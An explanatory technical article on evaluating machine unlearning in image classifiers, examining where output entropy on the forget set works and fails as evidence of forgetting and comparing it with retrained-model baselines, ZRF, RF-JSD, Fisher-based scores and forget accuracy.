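# Output entropy as a test of forgetting in image classifiers, and where it fails

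## What forgetting means for a classifier, and why entropy is taken as a sign of it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but a classifier trained on someone's photographs can still carry their influence after the company has deleted the files. Developers also want to remove the influence of images that turn out to be mislabelled, out of date or planted by an attacker. Training a new model without the unwanted images achieves this, but it takes about as much computation as the original training, and requests may keep arriving. Researchers have therefore proposed many methods that adjust the existing model using less computation, and anyone who uses one has to check whether it worked.

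A common check is to show the adjusted model the images it should have forgotten and measure how uncertain its predictions are, usually by their output entropy. Uncertain predictions are taken as a sign of forgetting, and confident ones as a sign of memory. The check is easy to run because it needs only the model's outputs. The argument for it is sensible, but one step is much weaker than the others, and identifying that step requires some definitions.

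### The classifier, the data and the models

An image classifier assigns a probability to each of K classes. Its last layer computes a score z_k for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive probabilities that sum to one, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability.

Unlearning divides the training images into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which contains the rest. The original model is trained on both, and an unlearning method changes it into the unlearned model. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, so the forget set cannot have influenced it. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual convention of treating the retrained model as the gold standard, which the unlearned model should approximate accurately with less computation.

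What the retrained model does with the forget set depends on how the images were chosen. In class forgetting, the forget set is every training image of one or more classes. In random-sample forgetting, it is a random selection across classes. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), for instance, removes 5,000 images, about a tenth of the training data, from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After class forgetting, the retrained model has had no training on the removed class and, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes, never assigns an image to it correctly. Forget accuracy, the share of forget-set images that a model still assigns to their original label, should therefore be zero. After random-sample forgetting, the retrained model has still been trained on thousands of other images from each class. It will classify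 most of the forgotten cat images correctly, for example, just as it would new images of cats. For this reason, *Representation Unlearning* (2026) treats ordinary forget accuracy as inapplicable to random-sample forgetting.

### Output entropy

The output entropy of a model on one image is the Shannon entropy of its predicted probabilities,

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

with 0 log 0 counted as 0. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when every class has 1/K. With natural logarithms the ceiling is about 2.30 for ten classes and 4.61 for a hundred. Suppose a ten-class model gives its top class 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly: the entropy is about 0.08. If the top class gets only 0.6, the entropy is about 1.55.

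Entropy measures how concentrated a prediction is, not whether it is right, because the formula doesn't use the correct label. Rearranging the ten probabilities among the ten classes leaves the entropy unchanged. For example, if a model assigns a 99% probability to "cat" for a picture of a cat, swapping that probability with the one for "truck" makes the prediction wrong but doesn't change the entropy.

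### From a confident prediction to a memory

Training lowers a classifier's output entropy on the training images. The classifier usually learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for an image of class y is −log p_y. This loss reaches zero only at p_y = 1, where the entropy is also zero. For K classes, the entropy is at most h(p_y) + (1 − p_y) log(K − 1), where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), and this bound approaches zero as p_y approaches 1. Empirically, large networks usually get close to p_y = 1 on nearly all their training images, but a short training run, strong regularisation or noisy labels can keep p_y well below 1.

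Classifiers tend to make less certain predictions on images from outside their training data. This regularity is also empirical, but looser, because it holds only on average over many images. The gap in certainty between training images and new ones narrows as a model generalises better, since a good classifier is nearly certain about most new photographs of cats too. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2020) bases its case for entropy on this gap. Networks tend to be overconfident on their training data, so higher confidence than expected on the forget set may indicate that the network trained on it.

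If an unlearning method has removed the influence of the forget set, the model should treat those images as it treats unseen ones, and their entropy should match their entropy under the retrained model. This usually means a rise, because classifiers tend to have lower entropy on training images than on unseen ones. The inference is sound because it follows from what successful unlearning means.

In practice, people reverse the inference and conclude from a rise in entropy that the memory has gone. The earlier steps don't support that assumption. It would hold if lost memory were the only thing that could raise entropy, but an unlearning method can also raise it by training the outputs directly. One of the methods that Li and colleagues propose does this explicitly. For forget images on which the original model is very confident, they train the model to match the target α·p + (1 − α)/K, a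 mixture of the original prediction p and the uniform distribution over the K classes. Because entropy is concave, the target's entropy is at least α·H(p) + (1 − α) log K. The rise comes from the choice of α, so observing it afterwards confirms that the training converged, but not that the influence of the images has left the weights.

Recent papers use entropy as a sign of forgetting both loosely and carefully. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes as a general rule that entropy is low for data the model has seen and higher for data that are unseen or unlearned. Its attack sorts prediction vectors into two clusters and takes the one with the higher average entropy to contain the forgotten classes. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for evaluating image unlearning, instead feeds entropies to a small classifier that guesses whether images were in the training data. It then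 measures how far the unlearned model's result is from the retrained model's, so unlike the first approach, it can detect when entropy has risen too much.

### Entropy as one readout among many

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) give the clearest account of what such a comparison can achieve in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, published at a computer-vision conference in 2020. They imagine an attacker who has the network's weights w and computes some quantity f(w) from them to learn about the forget set. They call f a readout function. Examples include forget accuracy, a membership test, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether an image was in its training data, a relearning test, which measures how quickly or fully the model relearns the forgotten images after a little further training, and the distribution of output entropy on the forget set.

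Their definition of forgetting is relative to the readout. Write D for the whole training set, D_r for the retain set and S for the unlearning procedure. Then S is optimal for f if there is some function S_0, which makes no use of the forget set, such that

KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S_0(w)) | D_r) ) = 0.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The equation compares distributions because training is random, and a different starting point or order of images produces different weights. The left-hand distribution is of the readout's values after training on all the data and then unlearning, and the right-hand one is of its values after training on the retain set alone and applying S_0. If the two are identical, nobody can use the readout to tell, at better than chance, whether the forget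 set was in the training data. A network that gives the same answer to every image also satisfies the equation, so the condition is useful only when accuracy on the retained classes is also good.

Golatkar and colleagues prove that the divergence between two readouts is never larger than the divergence between the distributions of the weights. Matching the weight distributions therefore protects against every readout, but matching one readout doesn't guarantee that any other will match. A follow-up paper, *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020), extends this reasoning to someone who sees only outputs. Information about the forget set can be lost between the weights and the output probabilities, but none can be added. More can be lost in computing entropy, which reduces K probabilities to one number.

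An unlearned model fails the definition if its entropies on the forget set differ from the retrained model's, in either direction, by more than the variation between training runs. Entropy far above the retrained model's can make the forget images easier to pick out than they were before unlearning. The literature calls this the Streisand effect, after attempts to hide something that draw attention to it. If the entropies agree, the unlearned model has passed for only one readout, and *Forgetting by Rewriting (2026)* argues more generally that output scores cannot prove forgetting.

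Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that what counts as forgetting depends on the application, so the retrained model is not always the right standard. For privacy, they want the error on the forget set to be only as high as the retrained model's, since a higher error could expose the images to a membership test. For removing a bias, they want the error to be as high as possible, because the old labels reflect behaviour that the model should never show. They also report the objection that retraining with different settings can produce a different model, so a method may score worse for failing to match one particular retrained network. The privacy criterion is the relevant one for judging a deletion request, and an entropy score means little without a retrained model, or a good substitute, to compare it with.

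### Two things that "information" can mean

People who ask whether the information is gone may mean either image traces or class recognition. Image traces are whatever the weights contain because those particular images were in the training data. Class recognition is the ability to tell the class apart from others, wherever that ability came from.

The definition above concerns only image traces. Golatkar and colleagues give the example of a face dataset, where anyone can guess without looking at the model that the people in the forget set have two eyes. Their definition includes only the information that the weights yield beyond what the retain set would have supplied.

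A retrained network can learn a lot or very little about the forgotten images from the retain set. In *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues grouped the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 into twenty broad ones and removed one original class from a group. A network retrained without any pictures of babies still placed 82% of them under "people", but a network retrained without rockets placed only 3% of them in their vehicle group. Neither network had seen the removed images. The first had learned most of what it needed to classify babies from other pictures of people, while the second had learned almost nothing about rockets from the remaining vehicles.

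A class can still be recognised from a model's representations even when the model has no output left for it. Representations are the vectors of activations that a hidden layer, usually the last before the classifier, produces for each image. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) froze the network and trained a linear probe, a new linear classifier, on its representations with the forgotten classes labelled. On CIFAR-100 the probe recognised 75.50% of test images from classes that the retrained network had never seen, against 4.61% with a randomly initialised network. The probe learned these classes from labelled examples, so its accuracy shows that features learned from other classes separate them well, not that the network stored them.

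Cai and colleagues call the removal of class recognition "knowledge deletion", and retraining does not achieve it. A retrained model should satisfy someone who wants their photographs to have no influence on a face-recognition service, but not someone who wants the service to be unable to recognise them, because a person with access to the model's features and a few photographs of them could train a probe to do so. Comparing a model's entropy with the retrained model's tests for traces of the images, and the result is not evidence about class recognition.

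### The unlearning methods that recur

Experiments on entropy keep returning to a small group of methods, all of which start from the original model.

- Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set alone, in the hope that the influence of the forget set fades.
- Negative gradient, also called gradient ascent, moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss on the forget set.
- Random labels gives the forget images random labels and trains on them. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, proposed a version of it alongside a method that subtracts stored training updates; "Amnesiac" in later comparisons usually means the relabelling.
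- SalUn, the method of Fan and colleagues, also relabels at random but changes only the weights that the gradient of the forgetting loss marks as most relevant.
- Bad Teacher, from Chundawat and colleagues, trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on forget images and the original model on retained ones.
- Boundary Shrink, a class-forgetting method, uses small adversarial changes to each forget image to find a wrong label for it, then fine-tunes on that label.
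- SCRUB, from Kurmanji and colleagues, pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and holds them close on the retain set.

Several of these methods directly change output entropy, which is what the check measures. When random labels change at every pass, the uniform prediction has the lowest expected loss, so entropy rises towards log K, where K is the number of classes. When each image keeps one wrong label, the network can learn that label and become confident again. Boundary Shrink tends to have the same result. Two methods could leave equally strong traces of the images in the weights and still produce entropies near opposite ends of the range.

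## Measuring entropy on the forget set and choosing what to compare it with

A mean entropy of 1.2 on the forget set means little by itself, because the value depends on how the evaluator ran the network and which logarithm they used. Small choices like these can make identical models appear to differ or hide real differences between models.

### From images to a set of entropies

The evaluator should first switch the network to the evaluation mode that deep-learning libraries provide, because some layers work differently during training. In training mode, dropout switches off a random share of the activations, so the same image gets a different entropy at every pass. Batch normalisation rescales activations by the mean and variance of the current batch in training mode, and by stored averages in evaluation mode. In training mode, an image's entropy therefore depends on the other images in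 its batch, and a batch containing only one forgotten class has unusual statistics. The evaluator should also give every model the same images, resized and normalised as in training but without random crops or flips. The softmax should use the class scores without a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities.

The second step is to compute one entropy per image. In terms of the class scores z_k, the entropy is

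H = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_k p_k z_k.

This equals −Σ_k p_k log p_k but avoids taking the logarithm of a probability that the computer has rounded to zero. Averaging the predictions before taking the entropy gives a different quantity from averaging the entropies. Ten certain predictions for ten different classes each have an entropy of 0, but their average is uniform over those classes and has an entropy of log 10.

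The evaluator then has to state the units. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. Dividing the entropy by log K, where K is the number of classes, gives a fraction of the maximum that doesn't depend on the base. The entropies of three predictions over ten classes are as follows.

| Prediction | Nats | Bits | Share of log K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.078 | 0.112 | 0.034 |
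| 0.6 on one class, 0.4 on another | 0.673 | 0.971 | 0.292 |
| 0.1 on every class | 2.303 | 3.322 | 1 |

The exponential of the entropy in nats is easier to picture, because it is the number of equally likely classes that would give the same entropy. For these predictions, it is about 1.1, 2 and 10.

Dividing entropy by log K makes datasets with different numbers of classes easier to compare, but it can cause an error in class forgetting. Suppose the evaluator retrains a ten-class network without one class and also removes that class's output. The retrained model's maximum entropy is then log 9, or 2.197 nats. A prediction spread evenly over the nine remaining classes has a normalized entropy of 1 for the retrained model, but the same prediction has 0.954 for an unlearned model that still has ten outputs. Reporting both entropies in nats, or dividing both by the same constant, avoids this.

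### Why the mean is not enough

The third step is to plot all the entropy values, because models with the same mean can behave differently. Suppose an unlearned ten-class model gives half of the forget set an entropy of 0.078 and the other half 2.303, for a mean of 1.19. It is still nearly certain about the first half and gives uniform predictions for the second. Another model could reach the same mean by being moderately unsure about every image, for instance with a probability of 0.725 on the top class and the rest spread evenly, which gives each image an entropy of 1.19. Someone whose photograph is in the first model's confident half would want to know which model they are dealing with.

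A histogram shows the difference, and two standard distances measure it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, which give the share of images at or below each entropy value. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 in this example. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount the entropy values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 1.11 nats.

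Two histograms can also match while the models disagree about every image, for example if each model is confident about the opposite half of the forget set. To check for this, the evaluator can also plot the difference between the two models' entropies for each image. It is also useful to draw the same histograms for retained images and for test images, which no model trained on. If entropy has risen by the same amount on all three sets, the method has made the whole network less certain, and the rise on the forget set is not specific to forgetting.

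### The retrained models as the reference

The fourth step is to compare the distribution with the one that retraining produces. Random-sample forgetting shows especially clearly that neither the lowest nor the highest possible entropy is the right target. Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, removed 100 random images from CIFAR-10 and retrained two networks without them. A vision transformer still classified 98.8% of the removed images correctly, and VGG11, a convolutional network, classified 91.0% correctly. Networks this accurate are usually confident about most of the images, so the right entropy is probably low for most of them and higher for a few hard ones. A method that raised all 100 to log K would again cause the Streisand effect, because the removed images would stand out from every other picture of the same classes.

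After class forgetting, the retrained model's entropy is usually higher, but it should stay below log K for two reasons. A network trained only on the other classes gives the missing class almost no probability, which limits the entropy to roughly log(K − 1). The forgotten images also tend to resemble some of the remaining classes more than others. A truck looks more like a car than like a frog, so a network trained without trucks is unlikely to give both classes equal probability when shown one.

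One retrained model is too few, because entropies vary from one training run to the next. With five, the evaluator can compute the distance between the entropy distributions of each of the ten pairs. These distances show how much variation arises when the forget set has had no influence. The evaluator then computes the distance from the unlearned model to each of the five retrained models. If these five distances are clearly larger than the ten between retrained models, the unlearned model fails the comparison. Ideally, the evaluator would also repeat the original training and the unlearning with several seeds, because forgetting is defined by comparing the distribution of results from unlearning with the distribution from retraining. Everything else, including the architecture, the training schedule and any pretrained starting point, should stay the same.

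Retraining five times takes far more compute than the unlearning method was meant to save, so this comparison is most useful for validating a method before anyone relies on it. The validation could use a smaller network or dataset, but that would leave open how well the result carries over to the large network.

### How published studies have compared entropies

Most published comparisons are looser than this. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied class forgetting in *Boundary Unlearning* and plotted entropy histograms for the retain set, the forget set and the test images. They tested Boundary Shrink and Boundary Expanding, which trains the network to put the forget images in an extra class and then deletes that class's output. In the original model, entropy was lower on the retain and forget sets than on the test images, as expected, since both sets were training data. In the retrained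 model, entropy on the forget set was clearly higher. The histograms for the two boundary methods looked more like the retrained model's, while training on random labels raised entropy on the forget set far above the retrained model's level.

They judged this by eye, which is enough to see that random labels overshot but not whether the boundary methods matched. They suggest that the high entropy under random labels might expose the forget set, for instance because the model predicts the same class for all of it. The histogram can't confirm this, since entropy doesn't depend on which class has the largest probability.

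For Boundary Shrink, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model for ten epochs at a very low learning rate, 10⁻⁵, and argue that the forgotten images ended up close to the new decision boundaries, where predictions are uncertain. Long training on fixed wrong labels would lower the entropy again, so the match in entropy may depend on stopping early and shouldn't be assumed for the method in general.

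In *FedQUIT*, Mora, Valerio and colleagues (2024) measured entropy in federated learning, where several devices, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. One client asks the others to remove its contribution, so its images form the forget set. For each image, the client copies the shared model's class scores, lowers the correct class's score to match the smallest, and trains the model to reproduce the altered scores. The remaining clients then continue training until test accuracy returns to the retrained model's level.

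The entropy comparison used a small pretrained vision transformer and CIFAR-100, divided unevenly among the clients. On the forget set, the original model's entropy was low, the retrained model's was higher, and the unlearned model's curve lay close to the retrained model's. On test images the three curves largely overlapped, so the rise was specific to the forget set, which a plot of the forget set alone could not have shown. The curves were again compared by eye, and the unlearned model was measured after the other clients had continued training. That timing can matter a great deal. With ResNet-18 on a similarly uneven split, forget accuracy was 8.0% immediately after unlearning and 34.6% after the further training, against 33.5% for the retrained model. Evaluators should therefore report when they measured.

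Mora and colleagues also tried setting the correct class's score to whatever value made the entropy of the training target as high as possible, and found that the model then forgot too little. A short calculation suggests why. Keep the relative probabilities of the wrong classes fixed, let R be the entropy among them, and give the correct class probability q. The total entropy is

h(q) + (1 − q)R, where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q),

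and it is highest at q = 1/(1 + e^R). Since R lies between 0 and log(K − 1), q lies between 1/K and 1/2. For a picture of a cat whose only plausible alternative is "dog", R is close to 0, so the target with the highest entropy still gives "cat" about half of the probability. Their usual rule never gives the correct class more than 1/K. Maximising entropy can therefore preserve a good deal of the original answer.

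*LoTUS* (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025) shows why the plot should include the retain set. Its method, also called LoTUS, smooths the predictions on forget images by a controlled amount, and it produced similar entropy distributions on the forget, retain and test sets. Random labelling left the retain set with much lower entropy than the other two. An attacker could use that gap to tell retained images from forgotten ones, even without knowing what the forget set's entropy should be.

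### When a test finds no difference

Foster and colleagues used a statistical test rather than relying on a visual comparison. Their unlearning method, Just in Time (JiT), needs only the trained model and the forget set. It trains the network to give nearly the same output for a forget image and for noisy copies of it. This flattens the network's function around the image and, for images near a decision boundary, tends to pull the boundary towards them. In the entropy experiment, they trained a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, unlearned class 0, and compared the unlearned model with the original model and a model retrained without that class.

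JiT raised the entropy on the forgotten class towards the retrained model's, while accuracy on the retained data fell from 99% to 97%. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test found no statistically significant difference in entropy from the retrained model at the 0.10 level. This test takes the difference in entropy for each image, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If neither model tends to give higher entropies, the two sums should be close.

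Foster and colleagues conclude that the two models behave similarly and have less knowledge of the forgotten images than the original, but the test supports a weaker conclusion. A p-value above 0.10 means only that the observed differences would be unsurprising if they were centred on zero. They might be just as unsurprising if the typical difference were 0.1 or 0.2 nats, depending on the number of images and how widely the differences varied. With few enough images, almost any two models would pass. An estimate of the difference with a confidence interval would show which values the data rule out, but the paper gives only the test result.

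Even with a larger sample, the test can miss large differences, because it detects an overall shift in one direction. In the earlier example, half of the unlearned model's entropies are 0.078 and half are 2.303. Suppose the retrained model's entropies are all 1.19. Half of the differences are then −1.11 and half are +1.11, so the two rank sums are equal. The test finds no difference, even if there are 5,000 images and the two models' entropies are far apart on every one.

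An equivalence test requires evidence that the means agree, instead of assuming that they do. The evaluator first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference in mean entropy that they would consider unimportant. They accept that the means agree only if a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. The variation between retrained models is a natural guide to δ. A small or noisy sample gives a wide interval, which makes it harder to conclude that the means agree. Since this test also compares only means, the evaluator still needs to measure the distance between the whole distributions.

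The Wilcoxon test treats the images as the sample, so a comparison of one unlearned model with one retrained model applies only to those two networks. Another seed, architecture or dataset could give a different result. For example, when Foster and colleagues used JiT to remove the rocket class from a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the unlearned model still classified 51.9% of the rockets correctly, against 0% for the retrained model. They didn't report entropies for that case, but the close match in the small network may not hold there.

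### Comparing with a random network when retraining is impossible

Retraining is sometimes impossible because the model is too large or part of the training data is no longer available. Several researchers have proposed scores for this situation that replace the retrained model with another reference.

Chundawat and colleagues introduced the zero retrain forgetting score, ZRF, which compares the unlearned model M with a randomly initialised network T. For a forget set of n images,

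ZRF = 1 − (1/n) Σ_i JS(M(x_i), T(x_i)).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the mean of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, ½KL(M ‖ m) + ½KL(T ‖ m), where m = (M + T)/2 is the average of the two predictions. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and reaches its maximum when no class has nonzero probability in both. That maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms and 0.693 with natural ones.

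An untrained network typically gives every class a similar probability. ZRF is therefore close to 1 when the unlearned model's predictions are nearly uniform, and it falls as they become more concentrated, much as entropy does. If the reference is exactly uniform, ZRF, like entropy, does not depend on the correct label.

Chundawat and colleagues recognise that a higher score isn't always better. In their example, a model that must forget pictures of Boeing aircraft, but has also trained on other aeroplanes, should still classify most Boeings as aeroplanes. They therefore regard scores near 0 and near 1 as equally undesirable. The ideal is the score a retrained model would get, and they suggest using the score on an unseen test set as a substitute.

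Their own results show how easily a method can exceed that ideal. In their experiments on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, with five removed subclasses and two networks, Bad Teacher scored higher than the retrained model in all ten cases (0.98 or 0.99, against 0.87 to 0.98). For ResNet-18 with the babies subclass removed, the original model scored 0.84, the retrained model 0.87 and the Bad Teacher model 0.98. Since Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate a random network on the forget images, a ZRF near 1 mainly shows that the training worked. Even so, they describe a rise from 0.87 to 0.99 for rockets as a sign of effective forgetting, without mentioning there that the retrained model scored 0.93.

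Absolute ZRF values are hard to interpret too. With a uniform reference and 20 classes, a completely certain prediction has a ZRF of about 0.15 with base-2 logarithms and 0.41 with natural ones. The original models scored between 0.84 and 0.93, although they classified 77% to 98% of the forget images correctly. Either the models were much less certain than their accuracy suggests, or the code scaled the divergence differently from the formula. It is safest to compare only ZRF scores produced by the same code.

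The test-set substitute works only if the retrained model responds similarly to the test images and the forget images. When Mora and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 evenly among ten clients and removed one, the retrained ResNet-18 classified 58.0% of the forgotten images and 58.3% of the test images correctly. When they divided the data unevenly, so that a client could hold much of the data for some classes, the figures were 33.5% and 51.0%. The test set was therefore a good stand-in for the forget set only in the even split. The problem is worse in class forgetting, because test images from outside the forgotten class belong to classes that the retrained model did train on.

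### Comparing with the original model on unseen images

Spartalis and colleagues divide what a model has captured about a set of images into global information, which it could have learned from other images with the same features, and information specific to that set. A model can have only global information about images it has never seen, so the original model's behaviour on unseen images should show how a model ought to treat the forget set once it has lost the information specific to that set.

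Their score, the retrain-free Jensen–Shannon divergence or RF-JSD, turns this idea into a comparison of class averages. For each class i, let P_i be the unlearned model's average prediction on forget images labelled i, and let Q_i be the original model's average prediction on unseen images labelled i. Then

RF-JSD = (1/K) Σ_i JS(P_i, Q_i).

The score's target is always zero, so it is easier to interpret than ZRF, whose ideal value changes with the model, the dataset and the forget set.

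The argument rests on two stated assumptions. The forget set must contain only some of each class's images, so that the retain set can still supply the global information. The forget set and the unseen images must also have the same distribution of visual features and classes. LoTUS also needs unseen images to run, and Spartalis and colleagues found that the second assumption can be relaxed somewhat for that purpose. On CIFAR-10, AI-generated images worked about as well as real ones. When computing the score, averaging within each class corrects for differences in class proportions but not for differences in the kinds of images within a class.

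A third assumption is that the original and retrained models respond to new images in the same way. They may not, because the original trained on more data. The difference should be small when the forget set is a tiny share of the data, but it could be substantial when the forget set is half the data or contains most of the examples of a class.

The first assumption confines RF-JSD to random-sample forgetting and similar cases. Suppose the forget set is every training picture of a cat. The original model still recognises most unseen cats, so Q_cat puts most of its probability on "cat". A correctly retrained model puts almost none there, so the two distributions barely overlap and the divergence for that class is close to its maximum. A model that had forgotten nothing about cats could score close to zero. For class forgetting, Spartalis and colleagues instead train LoTUS towards zero forget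 accuracy and evaluate it against a retrained model.

Where the assumptions hold, RF-JSD seems to rank methods much as a direct comparison with the retrained model does. Spartalis and colleagues tested this in ten settings, with two architectures, three datasets and forget sets of up to half the training data. For each setting, they correlated RF-JSD with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions, averaged over the forget images. The Pearson correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.92.

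This is good evidence that the score can help choose between methods. With only nine methods, though, one or two very poor ones could account for much of a high correlation. It is weaker evidence that a low score means successful forgetting. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the correlation unchanged, so the correlation doesn't show that a model with an RF-JSD near zero is close to the retrained model.

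In their largest experiment, they tried to make a vision transformer forget 5,000 images from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Retraining was impractical at this scale. In units of 10⁻⁴, where lower is better, the original model scored 1.22 before any unlearning. LoTUS scored 1.11, and the other eight methods scored between 1.23 and 3.16, so the original model did better than every method except LoTUS. Perhaps it already treated the forget images much like unseen ones on average, or perhaps the other methods' damage to the network outweighed what they removed. Either way, someone who saw only the score of 1.22 could not tell that the model had forgotten nothing.

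Sampling error makes small differences even harder to interpret. With 5,000 images across 1,000 classes, each class has only five images on average, so P_i and Q_i would differ by chance even if forgetting were perfect. An evaluator could estimate this chance difference by randomly splitting the unseen images in half and using the original model to compute the same score between the halves, adjusting for the smaller number of images in each.

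RF-JSD also can't replace a comparison of entropies, because it averages the predictions first. Suppose one model is certain that 90 of 100 cat pictures are cats and that the other ten are dogs. Another model gives every picture a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". Their class averages are identical, so the divergence between them is zero, but the entropy of each prediction is 0 for the first model and 0.325 nats for the second. This omission is serious because confidence on individual images is the usual sign of memory. For random-sample forgetting, the evaluator can check for such differences by plotting the unlearned model's entropies on the forget set beside the original model's entropies on unseen images from the same classes. This comparison relies on the same assumptions as RF-JSD but keeps one value per image.

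### Epistemic uncertainty is a different measurement

The word "uncertainty" also appears in a score that has little to do with output entropy. Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, measure uncertainty about the weights, given the data. They ask how far the weights could vary while still describing the forget set equally well. To estimate this they use the Fisher information, which describes how sensitively the model's probabilities respond to changes in the weights. For weights θ and a forget set D, they compute

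i(θ; D) = (1/|D|) Σ_(x,y)∈D Σ_j (∂ log p_θ(y | x) / ∂θ_j)²,

the average squared gradient of the correct label's log-probability, summed over all the weights. Their "efficacy" score is 1/i. Despite the name, a lower efficacy is supposed to mean better forgetting.

Calculating the efficacy score requires the weights and the correct labels, while output entropy needs neither. The two measures can also rank the same predictions in opposite orders. The gradient of log p_y with respect to the class scores has a squared length of (1 − p_y)² + Σ_(k≠y) p_k², which is one of the factors in the gradient with respect to the weights. With ten classes, this squared length is about 0.0001 when the model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.99, 0.90 when the prediction is uniform, and 1.98 when the model assigns a wrong class 0.99. If the other factors are similar, the efficacy score ranks the confident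 mistake as the most thoroughly forgotten of the three. Output entropy is 0.078 nats for both confident predictions and higher for the uniform one, so it ranks the uniform prediction as the most forgotten.

Computing i requires a separate gradient for every image. Becker and Liebig prove that the squared length of the average loss gradient is never larger than i, so its inverse is an upper bound on the efficacy score. This bound is faster to compute because it needs only one gradient for the whole forget set. It can be loose, because gradients from different images may point in opposite directions and cancel in the average.

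They tested the score on small fully connected networks, using 100 images per class from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On MNIST, training raised the efficacy score of the target images and forgetting generally lowered it again, as intended. But the score was very unstable for small forget sets. For a single image, it ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10¹³ across networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

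Like ZRF, the score has no fixed target. Its theoretical optimum is zero, but Becker and Liebig expect that even a retrained model will usually score above zero, because it can generalise from the remaining images to the forgotten ones. They therefore recommend using the score to compare unlearning methods.

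## Entropy beside accuracy: what each one shows and misses

Forget accuracy, one of the most common scores in unlearning papers, depends only on which class has the largest probability. Entropy doesn't depend on which class that is, so either score can change while the other stays the same.

Suppose a ten-class model's probability for "cat" on a picture of a cat falls from 0.99 to 0.2, with the rest spread evenly over the other classes. The entropy rises from 0.078 to 2.26 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30, but the prediction is still right.

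### Right or wrong label, low or high entropy

A prediction can be correct or wrong, with low or high entropy, which gives four kinds of prediction. The meaning of each depends on whether the forget set is a whole class or a random sample.

| Prediction on a forget image | After class forgetting | After random-sample forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, low entropy | The model still classifies the class, so forgetting has failed | Normal for most images, because a retrained model does the same, but also what a model that forgot nothing does |
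| Right label, high entropy | The class still comes first by a small margin, so forgetting is incomplete | Normal for a hard image; if common, the method has probably flattened the predictions |
| Wrong label, low entropy | The image resembles a retained class, or the method taught the model a false label | Normal for a few odd images; if common, the method probably taught false labels |
| Wrong label, high entropy | Often what a retrained model does, but also what training towards uniform predictions does | Normal for a hard image; if common, the method has gone too far |

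People usually take forgetting to mean that a model gives a wrong label with high entropy, and unlearned models often do this after class forgetting. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) measures such models' confidence on test images as the largest class probability. The models were much less confident about forgotten-class images that they assigned to a retained class than about retained-class images that they classified correctly. Entropy is always at least −log of the largest probability, so lower confidence raises the minimum possible entropy. For example, a largest probability of 0.5 means an entropy of at least 0.693 nats.

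The same paper uses this gap to find the forgotten class again. It takes synthetic images that the model assigns to a retained class with low confidence and treats them as likely stand-ins for the forgotten class. The uncertainty that an evaluator might count as forgetting can therefore help an attacker.

A confident wrong label can also be the correct outcome. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without automobiles and found that it labelled most automobiles as trucks. To measure this tendency, they fitted a simple classifier for each remaining class to separate its test images from other test images, using only the network's score for that class. They then recorded how many test images of the forgotten class each classifier accepted.

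The truck classifier accepted 90.1% of the automobiles with retrained networks, 35.2% after unlearning with random labels, 17.1% after gradient ascent and 6.5% after SalUn. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude that low or zero forget accuracy shows only superficial forgetting. Entropy can also miss the difference from retraining. A model that gives automobiles a 90% probability of being trucks, as the retrained model tends to, can have the same entropy and the same zero forget accuracy as one that gives them a 90% probability of being frogs.

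A model may do well on the look-alike score without having forgotten the class. Fine-tuning on the retain set reached 76.7%, closer to the retrained networks than any other existing method in the comparison. But a fine-tuned model can often still classify the class it was meant to forget, and it may give automobiles a high truck score simply because the two look alike. The score is therefore useful only alongside forget accuracy.

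### Error, entropy and relearning on the same networks

Golatkar and colleagues first compared these measures in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of ten celebrities that they assembled from a larger face dataset. Their main error comparison covers CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10. For each, they pretrained a small All-CNN, a network made of convolutional layers, on a related dataset with 100 classes.

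They then tried to remove either a whole class or 100 images from one class. The second task differs slightly from random-sample forgetting because the images all share a label, but it poses the same problem, since the retain set still contains many other images of that class.

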